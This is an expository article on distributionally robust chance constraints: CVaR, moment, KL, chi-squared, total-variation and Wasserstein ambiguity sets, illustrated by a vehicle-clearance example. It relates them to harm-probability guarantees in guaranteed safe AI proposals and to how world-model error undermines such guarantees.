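# Distributionally robust chance constraints against errors in a world model

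## Why a harm-probability bound can fail when the world model is wrong

A distributionally robust chance constraint limits the probability that a decision causes harm. The limit must hold under every probability distribution in some set, because nobody knows exactly which distribution is right. These constraints come from operations research, and they matter to AI safety because some proposals would let an AI system act only after a proof has bounded the probability of harm. Any such bound is derived from a world model, a mathematical description that predicts what follows from an action or policy. If the model is wrong, the bound can be wrong too, and a system that searches hard for good actions may choose the ones where the error is largest.

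### The chance constraint

Take the plain version first. A planner chooses a decision x, an uncertain quantity ξ then takes some value, and certain combinations of x and ξ count as harm. A chance constraint is the requirement

P(harm | x) ≤ ε

where P is the probability distribution of ξ and ε, the risk level, is the largest harm probability that the constraint permits. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, give 0.05 or less as the typical choice of a risk-averse planner. One of their examples is an electricity utility that minimizes its production costs while it keeps the probability of a shortfall at peak demand below a fixed level. Why tolerate any harm at all? Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe the chance constraint as a compromise: safety for every possible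 value of ξ could cost too much, or no decision might achieve it.

Chance-constrained programming grew out of the scheduling of heating oil production, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) studied in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Symonds worked at Esso Standard Oil). Demand for heating oil depends on the weather, and this uncertainty motivated the method, according to *Chemical and Petroleum*, a history from the operations research society INFORMS.

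Most of what follows uses a smaller example, in which a vehicle passes an obstacle with clearance x. The vehicle's lateral error ξ, the distance it drifts toward the obstacle, has mean 0. In the world model, ξ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so all lengths here are in units of the model's standard deviation. A collision happens when ξ ≥ x, and the risk level is ε = 0.01. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time, so 2.33 is the smallest clearance that meets this risk level under the model. A smaller clearance makes the trip faster, so a planner that minimizes travel time will choose x = 2.33.

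Now suppose the real standard deviation is 1.3. A clearance of 2.33 is then only 2.33/1.3 ≈ 1.79 standard deviations, so the collision probability is about 3.7%, nearly four times the cap. The planner calculated correctly but used the wrong distribution. Reducing the collision probability to 1% requires a clearance of 1.3 × 2.326 ≈ 3.02.

### CVaR, a stricter constraint under the same model

Chance constraints are awkward to compute with. Nemirovski and Shapiro point out that just checking one can require heavy simulation when ε is small, and that the set of permitted decisions may be non-convex: two permitted decisions can have a forbidden one on the straight line between them, which makes the search for the best decision much harder. So a good part of the literature works with a stricter substitute that has better geometry. This is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average loss in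 the worst ε share of cases. For a random loss Z,

CVaR(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[max(Z − τ, 0)] / ε }.

The minimizing τ is the threshold that only the worst ε share of losses exceeds, and the second term adds the average overshoot beyond it. For the vehicle, let Z = ξ − x, so that a positive loss is a collision. If the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is zero or less, then the smallest loss in that group is also zero or less, so collisions occur in at most 1% of cases. The CVaR constraint therefore implies the chance constraint. The converse fails because CVaR also depends on how large the worst losses are.

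The probability of harm is the expected value of a step function, which equals 0 while the loss is below zero and jumps to 1 above it. This jump destroys convexity. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a convex function that lies on or above it everywhere, so the new function's expected value is never less than the probability of harm. They show that a hinge (zero up to a point, then a rising straight line) gives the tightest bound among the functions their construction allows, and that the hinge at its best scale gives exactly the CVaR constraint. They credit Rockafellar and Uryasev with the idea of using CVaR this way.

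For a standard normal error, the average of the worst 1% is about 2.67, so the CVaR constraint requires a clearance of 2.67. The extra 0.34 helps protect against a bad model here, but only by accident, because its size depends on the shape of the model's own tail, not on how wrong the model might be.

| Clearance x | Where the clearance comes from | Collision probability in the model (standard deviation 1) | Collision probability if the real standard deviation is 1.3 |
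|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | Chance constraint in the model | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| 2.67 | CVaR constraint in the model | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 3.02 | Chance constraint with the real distribution | 0.1% | 1.0% |

### Guarantees relative to a world model

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems around guarantees of this sort. They argue that testing can reveal unsafe behavior, but that failing to find any proves little, especially for a system that meets new situations or adversaries. They call their proposed family of designs guaranteed safe AI. These designs would provide a quantitative guarantee using three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that people can audit, showing that the system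 satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof of safety or a bound on the probability of harm.

In the vehicle example, the world model is the normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the specification is "collide with probability at most 1%", and the verifier's certificate is the short calculation showing that a clearance of 2.33 suffices. The certificate is valid because the definition only requires the specification to hold relative to the world model, but that model is wrong, and the vehicle actually collides 3.7% of the time.

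Dalrymple and colleagues recognize this problem. Under their definition, the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. They also tell designers to assume that conditions will drift from those the model was based on, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, the verifier can take the model's uncertainty into account. Second, an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. Third, every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

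The last reply seems right, though it doesn't make the assumptions any truer. The second reply is weaker than it looks. It infers from the AI system's competence that an accurate model can exist, but the verifier needs an accurate model that people can inspect and trust. The system may predict much better than that model, and errors in the model are dangerous where the system has that advantage.

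Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the first reply with a small calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, then a policy with a proof of safety over n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 0.1% and 100 steps, this gives about 90%. But δ must bound the model's errors in the situations that the chosen policy brings about, so an error rate from ordinary driving is not a valid δ for a policy that takes the vehicle somewhere unusual.

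### Two kinds of model error

The model's standard deviation might be 1 instead of the real 1.3 for either of two quite different reasons.

In one case, the engineers estimated the standard deviation from too few observations. This causes statistical error, which is model error that comes from limited data and shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. With n recorded passes and normally distributed errors, the estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√(2n), which is 10% for 50 passes and 1% for 5,000. If the estimate is 10% low, at 0.9 when the true value is 1, the engineers set a clearance of 2.09 and the collision probability is 1.8%. Statistical theory lets them state in advance how large this kind of error is likely to be.

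In the other story, the engineers recorded their passes on dry roads, and the vehicle now drives in the rain. This is structural error, which more data of the same kind do not remove. It covers missing variables (here, road surface) and environments that have changed since the data were collected. Another 5,000 dry passes would, if anything, make matters worse, because they would narrow the engineers' confidence interval around an estimate near 1, which is wrong for wet roads.

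A road-testing example from Dalrymple and colleagues involves both statistical and structural error. They write that a vehicle that drives a million miles without a safety intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, so long as it stays in the same operating domain. This is slightly generous statistically, because at 95% confidence, a million miles without an intervention rule out only failure rates above about three per million. There is no such formula for the structural error. Human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, and the test miles contain no information about how much more.

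In practice the two kinds of error mix, and an engineer who sees a bad prediction often can't tell which one caused it. The distinction still matters because engineers can work out from data how much protection they need against statistical error, but for structural error they have to judge how the world might differ from the records.

Optimization makes either kind of error worse. An optimizer looks for the decision with the best objective value among those the model classes as safe, which can include decisions whose danger the model understates. Suppose the vehicle has a choice of 20 routes, all with a true standard deviation of 1, and the engineers have estimated each one separately with a typical error of 0.1. The estimates are right on average, and a route picked at random would break the 1% cap only slightly. But the planner wants the smallest clearance, so it picks the route with the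 lowest estimate, which will be around 0.81. That route passes at a clearance of 1.89, where the real collision probability is about 2.9%. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list the names that different fields use for this selection effect, including "the optimizer's curse" and "error maximization". Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Distributionally robust joint chance constraints*, warn that decisions based on an estimated distribution are often over-optimistic and violate the chance constraint under the true one. The problem grows when there are more options to search or the search is better.

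### Requiring the cap for a whole set of distributions

The robust form of the constraint gives up on naming the one correct distribution. In its place the engineers specify an ambiguity set 𝒫, the set of distributions under all of which the chance constraint must hold, and they require

sup { P(harm | x) : P in 𝒫 } ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the worst-case harm probability of the decision x. It is a supremum, or least upper bound, because distributions in the set may approach the worst case without reaching it. Below, "robust constraint" means this requirement. Many ambiguity sets have a center, called the reference distribution, which the engineers estimated from the model or the data. A radius limits how far a distribution in the set may lie from the reference distribution. Other sets have no center and contain every distribution that agrees with certain known facts, such as a mean and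 a variance.

For the vehicle, let 𝒫 contain all normal distributions with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.3. At any positive clearance, the widest distribution gives the highest collision probability, so the robust constraint is the ordinary one with 1.3 in place of 1. It requires a clearance of 3.02, which is 30% more than the minimum under the model alone. The extra clearance slows the vehicle on every trip, including those in dry conditions.

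If the true distribution belongs to 𝒫, the true harm probability can't exceed the worst case over 𝒫, so it is at most ε for every decision that satisfies the robust constraint. This holds however the planner found the decision and however many alternatives it searched. The plain constraint gives no similar guarantee, since a model that is accurate for most decisions may be badly off for the one the planner selects. Decisions can also change the distribution (a vehicle that passes at higher speed may also drift more), so 𝒫 has to contain the true distribution for each decision the planner might choose.

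If the true distribution lies outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds. If the engineers had only allowed for standard deviations up to 1.2, the robust constraint would have permitted a clearance of 2.79, with a real collision probability of about 1.6%. This is lower than 3.7% but still violates the bound. The robust constraint therefore still relies on an assumption about the world, but assuming that the true distribution is somewhere in a set is weaker than assuming it is one particular distribution, and so more likely to be correct.

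Whoever builds the set decides how much weaker. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe the two extremes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the set contains only the true distribution, the problem reduces to ordinary optimization under a known distribution. If it contains every distribution on the possible values of ξ, probabilities no longer matter and the planner must guard against each possible value, as in the older method called robust optimization. For a vehicle whose error could in principle take any value, no clearance is then enough. If the error physically cannot exceed 6, any clearance above 6 is enough, but the vehicle must go much slower. The useful sets are between these extremes.

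Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI allows the guarantee to rest on a set of world models. They doubt that anyone can model human behavior both accurately and interpretably, so they suggest that the world model specify a class of possible behaviors and that the verifier check the specification against each one. A distributionally robust chance constraint also has to hold for every member of a set, and it requires the probability of harm to stay below a stated limit under each one.

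Kuhn and colleagues trace optimization under a set of distributions to Herbert Scarf, who studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. His work dates from 1958, the same year the heating oil paper introduced the chance constraint. Researchers combined the two ideas in the 2000s. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization*, studied the worst case of an investor's value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with a small fixed probability. In 2006 Calafiore and El Ghaoui treated constraints that must hold with high probability under every distribution in a given class. That same year Erdogan and Iyengar (2006), in *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization*, used a ball containing all distributions within a distance β of a central one. They approximated the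 constraint by drawing samples from the central distribution and imposing a robust constraint around each sample. Nemirovski and Shapiro also extended their convex approximations to sets of distributions. Like Erdogan and Iyengar, they called such constraints "ambiguous", while Calafiore and El Ghaoui called theirs "distributionally robust". According to Rahimian and Mehrotra, the second term became standard after Delage and Ye used it for the wider field.

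## Ambiguity sets built from moments and from likelihood ratios

Engineers who use an ambiguity set of normal distributions assume a bell shape, often without good reason. Two well-established methods avoid this assumption. Engineers can fix only a few summary numbers, such as the mean and the standard deviation, or they can limit how strongly a distribution may reweight the outcomes of the reference distribution. Both methods lead to formulas short enough to work by hand, but they require the vehicle to keep widely different clearances.

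### Fixing the mean and the standard deviation

A moment ambiguity set contains every distribution whose moments (averages of powers of the uncertain quantity) have given values or lie within given bounds. For the vehicle, the set contains all error distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3, whatever their shape. The worst-case probability of a big error is the highest probability that any distribution in this set gives it.

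Let the error ξ have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and pick any number u ≥ 0. Whenever ξ − μ is at least t, the ratio (ξ − μ + u)²/(t + u)² is at least 1. The ratio is never negative, so its average can't be smaller than the probability that ξ − μ reaches t. That average is easy to calculate:

P(ξ − μ ≥ t) ≤ (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

This holds for every u, and the right-hand side is smallest at u = σ²/t, which gives Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided form of Chebyshev's:

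P(ξ − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for t gives the clearance that satisfies the robust constraint:

x ≥ μ + σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.01 the multiplier is √99 ≈ 9.95, compared with 2.33 for a normal distribution. With σ = 1.3, the vehicle needs a clearance of 12.93.

A better proof could not reduce this figure, because some distribution in the set attains the bound. For example, a vehicle could be 0.13 to the safe side of its line on 99% of passes and 12.93 toward the obstacle on the other 1%. Its error would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. For any smaller positive clearance, a similar two-valued distribution puts more than 1% of its probability exactly at that clearance.

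Safety conditions usually involve several uncertain quantities at once. Let x now be a vector of decisions and ξ a vector of uncertain coefficients, with harm when ξᵀx > b. If ξ has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, then ξᵀx has mean μᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀΣx), and the robust constraint becomes

μᵀx + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b.

The formula is exact, since every one-dimensional distribution with this mean and variance comes from some joint distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It is a second-order cone constraint, meaning that the length of a vector that depends linearly on x must not exceed a linear function of x. Such constraints describe convex sets, and standard solvers handle them well. Assuming a normal distribution gives the same formula with 2.33 in place of 9.95, so dropping that assumption makes the decision more cautious but no harder to compute. *Ambiguous Chance-Constrained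 Binary Programs under Mean-Covariance Information* (Zhang, Jiang and Shen, 2016) derives the same kind of constraint for yes-or-no decisions, under two different moment sets.

In practice the engineers estimate the moments too. Jiang and Guan (2013), in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*, use a set proposed by Delage and Ye that allows for estimation error. The true mean may lie up to √γ₁ estimated standard deviations from its estimate, and the average squared deviation from the estimated mean may be up to γ₂ times the estimated variance. Suppose the engineers estimate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and choose γ₂ = 1.69 to allow for the true standard deviation of 1.3. If they treat the estimated mean as exact, the clearance is again 12.93. If they allow the mean to be off by 0.1, the clearance rises only to 13.00, because nearly all of it is needed to cover the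 unknown shape of the distribution.

### Assuming a single peak

The lurching vehicle is implausible as a prediction. Errors often cluster around one value and become steadily rarer away from it, and restricting the ambiguity set to such single-peaked distributions reduces the margin needed.

Pukelsheim (1994) credits Vysochanskij and Petunin with the relevant bound and names an inequality published by Gauss in 1821 as a forerunner. For a single-peaked distribution, the probability of landing more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, on either side, is at most 4/81, or just under 5%. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about shape, gives 1/9. So the single peak reduces the bound by a factor of 4/9. Vysochanskij and Petunin later showed that their result also holds for distances from a point other than the mean, and this makes it possible to repeat the Cantelli argument. Measure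 distances from μ − u, minimize over u as before, and the result is

P(ξ − μ ≥ t) ≤ (4/9) · σ²/(σ² + t²), for t² ≥ (5/3)σ².

This is the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, which Mercadier and Strobel (2021) study in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*. For risk levels up to 1/6, the margin is σ√(4/(9ε) − 1). At ε = 0.01 this is 6.59σ, so the vehicle needs a clearance of 8.57, about a third less than before. If the engineers also know that the error is symmetric, they can halve the two-sided bound, which reduces the clearance to 6.13.

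The worst distribution is still odd, with an error of −0.20 on 97% of passes and an error spread evenly between −0.20 and 12.95 on the other 3%. But it no longer has a separate lump of probability far from the center.

Whether the engineers may rule out such a lump depends on what causes the errors. If a vehicle occasionally hits ice and skids a long way, its error distribution has a second, smaller peak far out. At a clearance of 8.57, the vehicle can collide on up to 2.25% of passes if the distribution has the same mean and standard deviation but is not restricted to a single peak. Records from dry roads may show a single peak and still provide no evidence about errors on ice. The smaller margin therefore requires the additional assumption that the distribution has only one peak.

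### Why more data leave a moment set wide

With more data, the engineers' estimates of the mean and standard deviation approach the true values, and the ambiguity set approaches the set of all distributions with those values. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, very different distributions can share the same moments, so a moment set always keeps some distributions that plentiful data would make implausible.

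After five million passes, the engineers might be certain that the standard deviation is 1.3 and have a histogram that follows a normal curve almost perfectly. But the moment set uses only the standard deviation, so it still contains the lurching vehicle's distribution, and the required clearance stays at 12.93 although 3.02 would be enough. Adding a third or fourth moment would exclude some distributions, but any finite list of moments would still leave some excess clearance.

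A wide margin does give some protection against structural error, such as a wrong standard deviation. Suppose the engineers use the dry-road value of 1 and set a clearance of 9.95. If the real standard deviation is 1.3, Cantelli's inequality limits the collision probability to 1.7%, whatever the distribution's shape. Under the normal model, the same mistake leads to a collision probability of 3.7%.

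### Limiting the likelihood ratio

The other construction starts from a reference distribution P₀. For another distribution P, the likelihood ratio L of an outcome is its probability (or probability density) under P divided by the same quantity under P₀. A ratio of 3 means the outcome is three times as likely under P as under P₀. If all the ratios equal 1, the two distributions are the same.

A φ-divergence condenses these ratios into one number. It is the average of φ(L) under P₀, where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Three choices are common:

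- Total variation has φ(L) = ½|L − 1|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ give to any single event.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has φ(L) = L ln L.
- Chi-squared divergence has φ(L) = (L − 1)².

The ambiguity set contains every distribution P whose divergence from P₀ is at most the radius. Such sets are still used, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) builds larger sets from components that include KL, chi-squared and moment sets.

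For a chance constraint, all of them lead to the same simple result. Let q be the harm probability of some decision under P₀, and ask how small the divergence can be if P raises this probability to p. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every harmful outcome by the same factor, p/q, and that of every harmless outcome by (1 − p)/(1 − q). Because φ is convex, uneven factors with the same totals can't give a lower average. The minimum divergence is therefore

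q φ(p/q) + (1 − q) φ((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The decision enters here only through q. The worst-case harm probability is the largest p that the radius allows, and it increases with q. So there is a threshold ε′ < ε such that the worst case stays within ε exactly when q ≤ ε′. The robust constraint is therefore the ordinary chance constraint under the reference distribution, with risk level ε′ instead of ε.

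Jiang and Guan prove this for φ-divergences in general. Hu and Hong (2013) prove it for KL by a different method in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*. The result holds for any definition of harm, including the failure of at least one of several safety conditions. The adjusted risk level for each set follows from the expression above, with p = ε and q = ε′.

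**Total variation, radius θ.** The worst case adds θ to the harm probability, so

ε′ = ε − θ.

Jiang and Guan leave out the factor ½ in their definition, so they subtract half of their radius.

**Chi-squared, radius d.** The adjusted level solves (ε − ε′)²/(ε′(1 − ε′)) = d. For ε below one half, Jiang and Guan give the solution in closed form:

ε′ = ε − [√(d² + 4dε(1 − ε)) − (1 − 2ε)d]/(2d + 2).

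**KL, radius η.** The adjusted level solves kl(ε, ε′) = η, where

kl(ε, ε′) = ε ln(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − ε′)).

ε′ has no simple closed form, but a computer can find it almost instantly by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval that contains the solution.

In Hu and Hong's table for KL divergence, with ε = 0.05, a radius of 0.01 halves the risk level to 0.025, a radius of 0.1 lowers it to 0.0027, and a radius of 1 lowers it to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The adjusted level is positive at every radius, whereas with total variation it reaches zero when the radius equals ε. Hu and Hong note a similar restriction in Erdogan and Iyengar's work, where the radius can't exceed the risk level.

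A positive ε′ can still be useless in practice. At ε′ = 4 × 10⁻¹¹, the planner relies on the extreme tail of the reference distribution, which nobody has enough observations to check. Hu and Hong also warn about using KL sets to limit the average loss instead of the probability of harm. If the loss has a heavy tail under the reference distribution, its worst-case average is infinite at any radius. The chance constraint doesn't have this problem, because a probability can't exceed 1.

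Jiang and Guan prove that ε′ rises back to ε as the radius shrinks to zero. With plenty of data, the engineers can therefore approach the ordinary chance constraint, which they can never do with a moment set. This helps only if the reference distribution also approaches the true one.

### The vehicle under each set

In this example, the reference distribution is the model, a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the real standard deviation is 1.3. We compare the clearance each set requires when its radius is just large enough to include the real distribution.

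The KL divergence of the real distribution from the model is ½(1.3² − 1 − ln 1.3²) ≈ 0.083. Using this value as the radius gives an adjusted risk level of about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. A standard normal error exceeds 4.76 with that probability, so the vehicle needs a clearance of 4.76. At that clearance, its real collision probability is only about 0.012%.

The chi-squared divergence is 1/(1.3√(2 − 1.3²)) − 1 ≈ 0.38. This gives ε′ ≈ 0.00025 and a clearance of 3.48. For total variation, the two bell curves cross at errors of ±1.13. The model puts 0.126 more probability between these points than the real distribution does, so the radius must be 0.126. This is far above ε = 0.01, so no clearance is enough.

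The next table adds a much smaller error, in which the real standard deviation is 1.01. An estimate from 5,000 passes is typically off by about this much.

| Ambiguity set, just large enough to contain the real distribution | Clearance if the real standard deviation is 1.01 | Clearance if it is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distributions only | 2.35 | 3.02 |
| Chi-squared | 2.38 | 3.48 |
| KL | 2.38 | 4.76 |
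| Total variation | 2.56 | None is enough |
| Known mean and standard deviation, single peak | 6.66 | 8.57 |
| Known mean and standard deviation | 10.05 | 12.93 |

For the small error, KL and chi-squared balls require almost no more clearance than the real distribution does. For the large error they require more, because a ball big enough to contain the real distribution also contains much worse ones. The real distribution diverges from the model by being wider everywhere, including in the harmless middle, while the worst distribution in the ball diverges only by moving probability into the harmful tail. At a clearance of 4.76, the worst distribution in the KL ball makes every collision about 10,500 times as likely as the model does and everything else about 1% less likely.

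When collisions become R times as likely and reach a total probability of ε, the KL divergence grows roughly like ε ln R and the chi-squared divergence roughly like εR. At a 1% risk level, a chi-squared radius of 0.38 therefore allows collisions to become only about 40 times as likely. The total variation distance never exceeds ε, however large R is, so a radius above ε allows any R. At the same 1% risk level, if a total variation set is large enough to include an error of more than about 2% in the standard deviation, no clearance satisfies the chance constraint.

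If the real standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41 or more, the chi-squared divergence from the model is infinite, so no radius is large enough to include the real distribution, even though chi-squared looks like the best choice in the table. The KL divergence remains finite for every normal distribution.

Jiang and Guan compared a KL set with a moment set on stock returns from 2008 to 2011. In each of 100 runs they picked four assets at random from a list of 30, built the sets from the latest 2,000 days of returns, and updated the portfolio every 30 trading days. The KL portfolios ended with an average wealth of 1.118 (standard deviation across runs 0.194), the moment portfolios with 1.010 (0.166), and a benchmark that maximized past average returns with 0.991 (0.507). The moment portfolios did best while the market was depressed in 2008 and 2009.

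That fits the idea that a wider set helps when the environment stops resembling the records, though one financial crisis is weak evidence. Jiang and Guan also solved the moment version with a conservative approximation, which may partly explain why its solutions were cautious. They didn't test an ordinary chance constraint, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from the ambiguity set and how much from having any risk limit.

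### The ranking of decisions stays the same

Turning a robust constraint into an ordinary one is convenient, but all three sets have the weakness that the worst case depends on a decision only through its harm probability under the reference distribution. If decision A looks safer than decision B in the model, A can't look worse than B under the robust constraint.

Hu and Hong prove a closely related result for a planner that minimizes the probability of harm. Any decision that is optimal in the model is also optimal for the worst case over a KL ball of any radius. They present this as an advantage, since solving the original problem also solves the robust one, but it helps less when the planner exploits model error. Suppose two routes have the same harm probability in the model, but the engineers have driven one 10,000 times and the other never. With a common radius, both routes get the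 same worst case. In the earlier example with 20 estimated standard deviations, the planner would still choose the route with the lowest estimate, which was low mostly by luck. The KL set would add clearance but wouldn't steer the planner toward a route that the engineers understand better. For that, the engineers would have to use a larger radius for unfamiliar routes, so they would need to know in advance which routes those are.

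### Harms that the model rules out

Suppose the world model includes a steering limiter that always keeps the error below 3. At a clearance of 3.1, the harm probability in the model is zero. A KL or chi-squared set can only multiply that probability by some factor, so the worst case is also zero at every radius. If the real limiter fails on 2% of passes and the vehicle then drifts past 3.1, the collision probability is twice the cap.

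The mathematical condition behind this is absolute continuity of P with respect to P₀, which means that every event with probability zero under P₀ also has probability zero under P. Hu and Hong note that KL divergence presupposes it, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists the resulting restriction as a well-known shortcoming of such sets. For KL and chi-squared, the restriction arises because φ(L)/L grows without limit as L does, so moving any probability to an outcome that has probability zero under P₀ makes the divergence infinite.

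For total variation, φ(L)/L never rises above ½, so the set may place probability up to θ on outcomes that the model excludes. A set of radius 0.02 would include the vehicle with the failing limiter, but no clearance would then meet a 1% risk level. That is the right result if nobody knows how far the vehicle drifts when the limiter fails.

The problem is worst when the reference distribution divides all its probability equally among the recorded observations. A KL ball around it contains only reweightings of those observations. If the true error can take any value in a continuous range, the true distribution is outside the ball at every radius, so the guarantee never applies.

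Jiang and Guan's repair is to smooth the data with a kernel density estimate. For N recorded errors ξ₁, …, ξ_N, the smoothed density at z is

(1/(Nh)) Σ H((z − ξᵢ)/h),

where H is a small bump, such as the standard normal density, and h is its width. Each recorded error becomes a narrow bell curve centered on the recorded value. A normal curve is positive everywhere, so no range of errors has probability zero any longer, and the smoothed density still converges to the true one as data accumulate.

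But the probability that smoothing gives to a rare harm depends heavily on the width h. Suppose the largest of 5,000 recorded errors is 3 and the vehicle passes at a clearance of 4. With h = 0.2, the smoothed harm probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, nearly all of it from the largest error. A KL ball of radius 0.083 raises this to a worst case of about 0.5%. With h = 0.1, the worst case is about 0.15%. Halving h cuts the worst-case probability by about two thirds, although the road and the records are the same. Engineers normally choose h to fit the bulk of the data, where halving it would matter much less.

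Smoothing also spreads probability only over variables that the engineers recorded. If ξ contains only the lateral error, the smoothed distribution allows for larger lateral errors but assigns no probability to a pedestrian stepping into the road. The engineers have to add a variable for the pedestrian to the world model.

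## Wasserstein balls and the cost of moving probability into harm

KL and chi-squared divergences compare two distributions outcome by outcome and ignore how close the outcomes are to each other, even for errors of 3.0 and 3.1. Ambiguity sets built on them therefore can't include a harm slightly beyond those in the model or the records. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so an ambiguity set built on it contains distributions with outcomes that are near the recorded ones but not identical to them.

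### Distance as a transport cost

Think of a distribution as sand of total weight 1, spread along a line. Carrying a weight w over a distance d costs w times d. The type-1 Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the cost of the cheapest way to rearrange P into Q:

W₁(P, Q) = inf E[‖ξ − ξ′‖].

The infimum runs over all joint distributions of a pair (ξ, ξ′) in which ξ has distribution P and ξ′ has distribution Q. Each joint distribution is a transport plan because it specifies how much probability moves from each starting point to each destination. The norm ‖·‖ gives the ground distance between two single outcomes, which for the vehicle is the difference between two lateral errors. The Wasserstein distance is 0.3 whether every error shifts by 0.3 toward the obstacle or 1% of the errors shift by 30 and the rest stay put.

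The Wasserstein ball of radius θ contains every distribution within distance θ of the reference distribution. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, suggest viewing the radius as a transport budget, since the ball contains exactly the distributions one can make from the reference at a transport cost of at most θ. Their reference is the empirical distribution, which gives each of N recorded outcomes probability 1/N. They credit Pflug and Wozabal with first proposing such a ball as an ambiguity set in 2007, and add that researchers long expected these balls to lead to very hard optimization problems.

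Unlike a KL ball, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius around the empirical distribution contains continuous distributions, because spreading each record's probability over a small enough region moves it only a short distance. If the true distribution has a finite mean, a large enough type-1 Wasserstein ball contains it.

### The worst case, nearest samples first

The worst-case harm probability is the largest probability that an adversary can place in the harmful region by rearranging the empirical distribution at a total transport cost of at most θ. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, independently worked out the adversary's best strategy within days of each other. For recorded samples, the strategy is as follows.

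1. Measure the distance from each sample to the closest harmful outcome. A sample that is already harmful has distance 0.
2. Put the samples in order, so that d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_N.
3. Move the first sample to its closest harmful outcome, which costs d₁/N. Then move the second, the third and so on.
4. When the remaining budget no longer pays for a whole sample, move the fraction of it that the budget covers and leave the rest where it was.

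Every sample has the same probability, so moving any one of them into the harmful region adds the same amount to the probability of harm, and the nearest samples use the least budget. Moving a sample deeper into the region would use more budget without adding to that probability. Gao and Kleywegt point out that the resulting distribution has at most N + 1 distinct outcomes, since the adversary splits at most one sample.

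Suppose the engineers have 100 recorded outcomes, and for some decision the five nearest to harm lie at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 from it. None of the outcomes is harmful, so the empirical harm probability is zero. With a radius of 0.02, the adversary can move outcomes a total distance of 100 × 0.02 = 2.0. That is exactly enough to move the nearest four into harm, so the worst-case harm probability is 4%. A radius of 0.025 raises the total to 2.5, which leaves 0.5 after the first four. The fifth outcome is 1.0 from harm, so the adversary can move only half of its probability, and the worst case is 4.5%. With a radius of 0.03, the adversary can move all of it, and the worst case is 5%.

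Could a cleverer rearrangement do more damage? Blanchet and Murthy rule this out with a duality argument, which is short enough to give here. Pick any price λ ≥ 0 per unit of distance. Then

worst-case harm probability ≤ λθ + (1/N) Σ max(1 − λdᵢ, 0),

where the sum runs over all N samples. To see why, follow a bit of probability from sample i to its destination. If the destination is harmful, the bit has traveled at least dᵢ, so λ times the distance traveled plus max(1 − λdᵢ, 0) is at least 1. If the destination is harmless, the same expression is at least 0. Averaging over the whole plan gives the bound. In the example with radius 0.025, set λ = 1. The first term is 0.025. In the sum, the four nearest samples contribute 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the others contribute nothing, so the second term is 0.02. The bound is 4.5%, which the adversary actually reaches by moving the nearest samples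 first.

### The partial-sum test

To check the robust constraint, the engineers don't need to compute the worst case. They can ask what it would cost the adversary to bring the harm probability up to ε. The cheapest way is to move the nearest εN samples, so Chen and colleagues obtain the following test. For θ > 0, a decision satisfies the robust constraint if and only if

(1/N) Σ dᵢ ≥ θ, with the sum over the εN smallest distances.

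In the example with ε = 0.05, the five smallest distances add up to 3.0, and dividing by 100 gives 0.03. The decision passes at any radius up to 0.03. At exactly 0.03, the adversary can raise the probability of harm to 5% but no higher, which the constraint permits. If εN is not a whole number, the sum includes only a fraction of the last distance. For ε = 0.045, it includes half of the fifth distance and comes to 2.5. Dividing by 100 gives 0.025, the radius at which the worst case was 4.5%.

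The radius θ must be positive. Chen and colleagues note that at θ = 0 the inequality holds for every decision, even one that is harmful in half of the samples, because a sum of distances is never negative. At any positive radius, a decision that is harmful in εN or more samples fails because the sum is zero.

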